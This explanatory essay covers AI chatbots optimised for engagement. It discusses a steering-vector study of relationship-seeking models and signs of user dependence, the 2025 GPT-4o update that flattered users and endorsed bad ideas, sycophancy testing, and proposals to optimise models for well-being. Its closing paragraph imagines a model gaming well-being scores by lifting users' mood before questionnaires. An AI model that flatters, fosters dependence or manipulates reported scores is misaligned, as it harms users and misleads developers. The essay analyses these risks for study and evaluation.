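First impressions can mislead developers even when users rate honestly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its attempts to form a relationship with the user. Every weekday for four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five resulting versions. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk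 to 4 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful at any stage.

A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would therefore have chosen the relationship-seeking kind and overestimated how much people would like it a month later. The researchers also looked for people who came to like the AI less while feeling sadder each week when the conversations ended, which they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version rather than one that avoids a relationship. The pattern is statistical and not a diagnosis, and most participants did not show it.

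In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

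GPT-4o is long outdated, and developers now test for sycophancy directly. OpenAI said after withdrawing the update that it would add sycophancy to its release checks, and it has since added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source testing tool from October 2025, scores simulated conversations for sycophancy and for encouraging a user's delusions. Such tests can detect another flattering update before release, but they measure only the model's replies, not the effects on users.

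*Position* (2026) calls for models optimised for well-being and argues that existing training approaches do not aim at long-term well-being. A model can pass its safety tests and still be optimised for short-term engagement. *Position* also acknowledges that people may resent heavy-handed guidance from a model optimised for well-being and stop using it.

Training on well-being scores could also go wrong the way training on approval did. A model rewarded when users report feeling well might learn to put them in a good mood just before the questionnaire, or to persuade them that they are doing fine. Developers could reduce that risk by keeping the scores out of training and using them only to choose between finished models. They could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions, then ask everyone, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, about their symptoms and social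 contact some weeks later.
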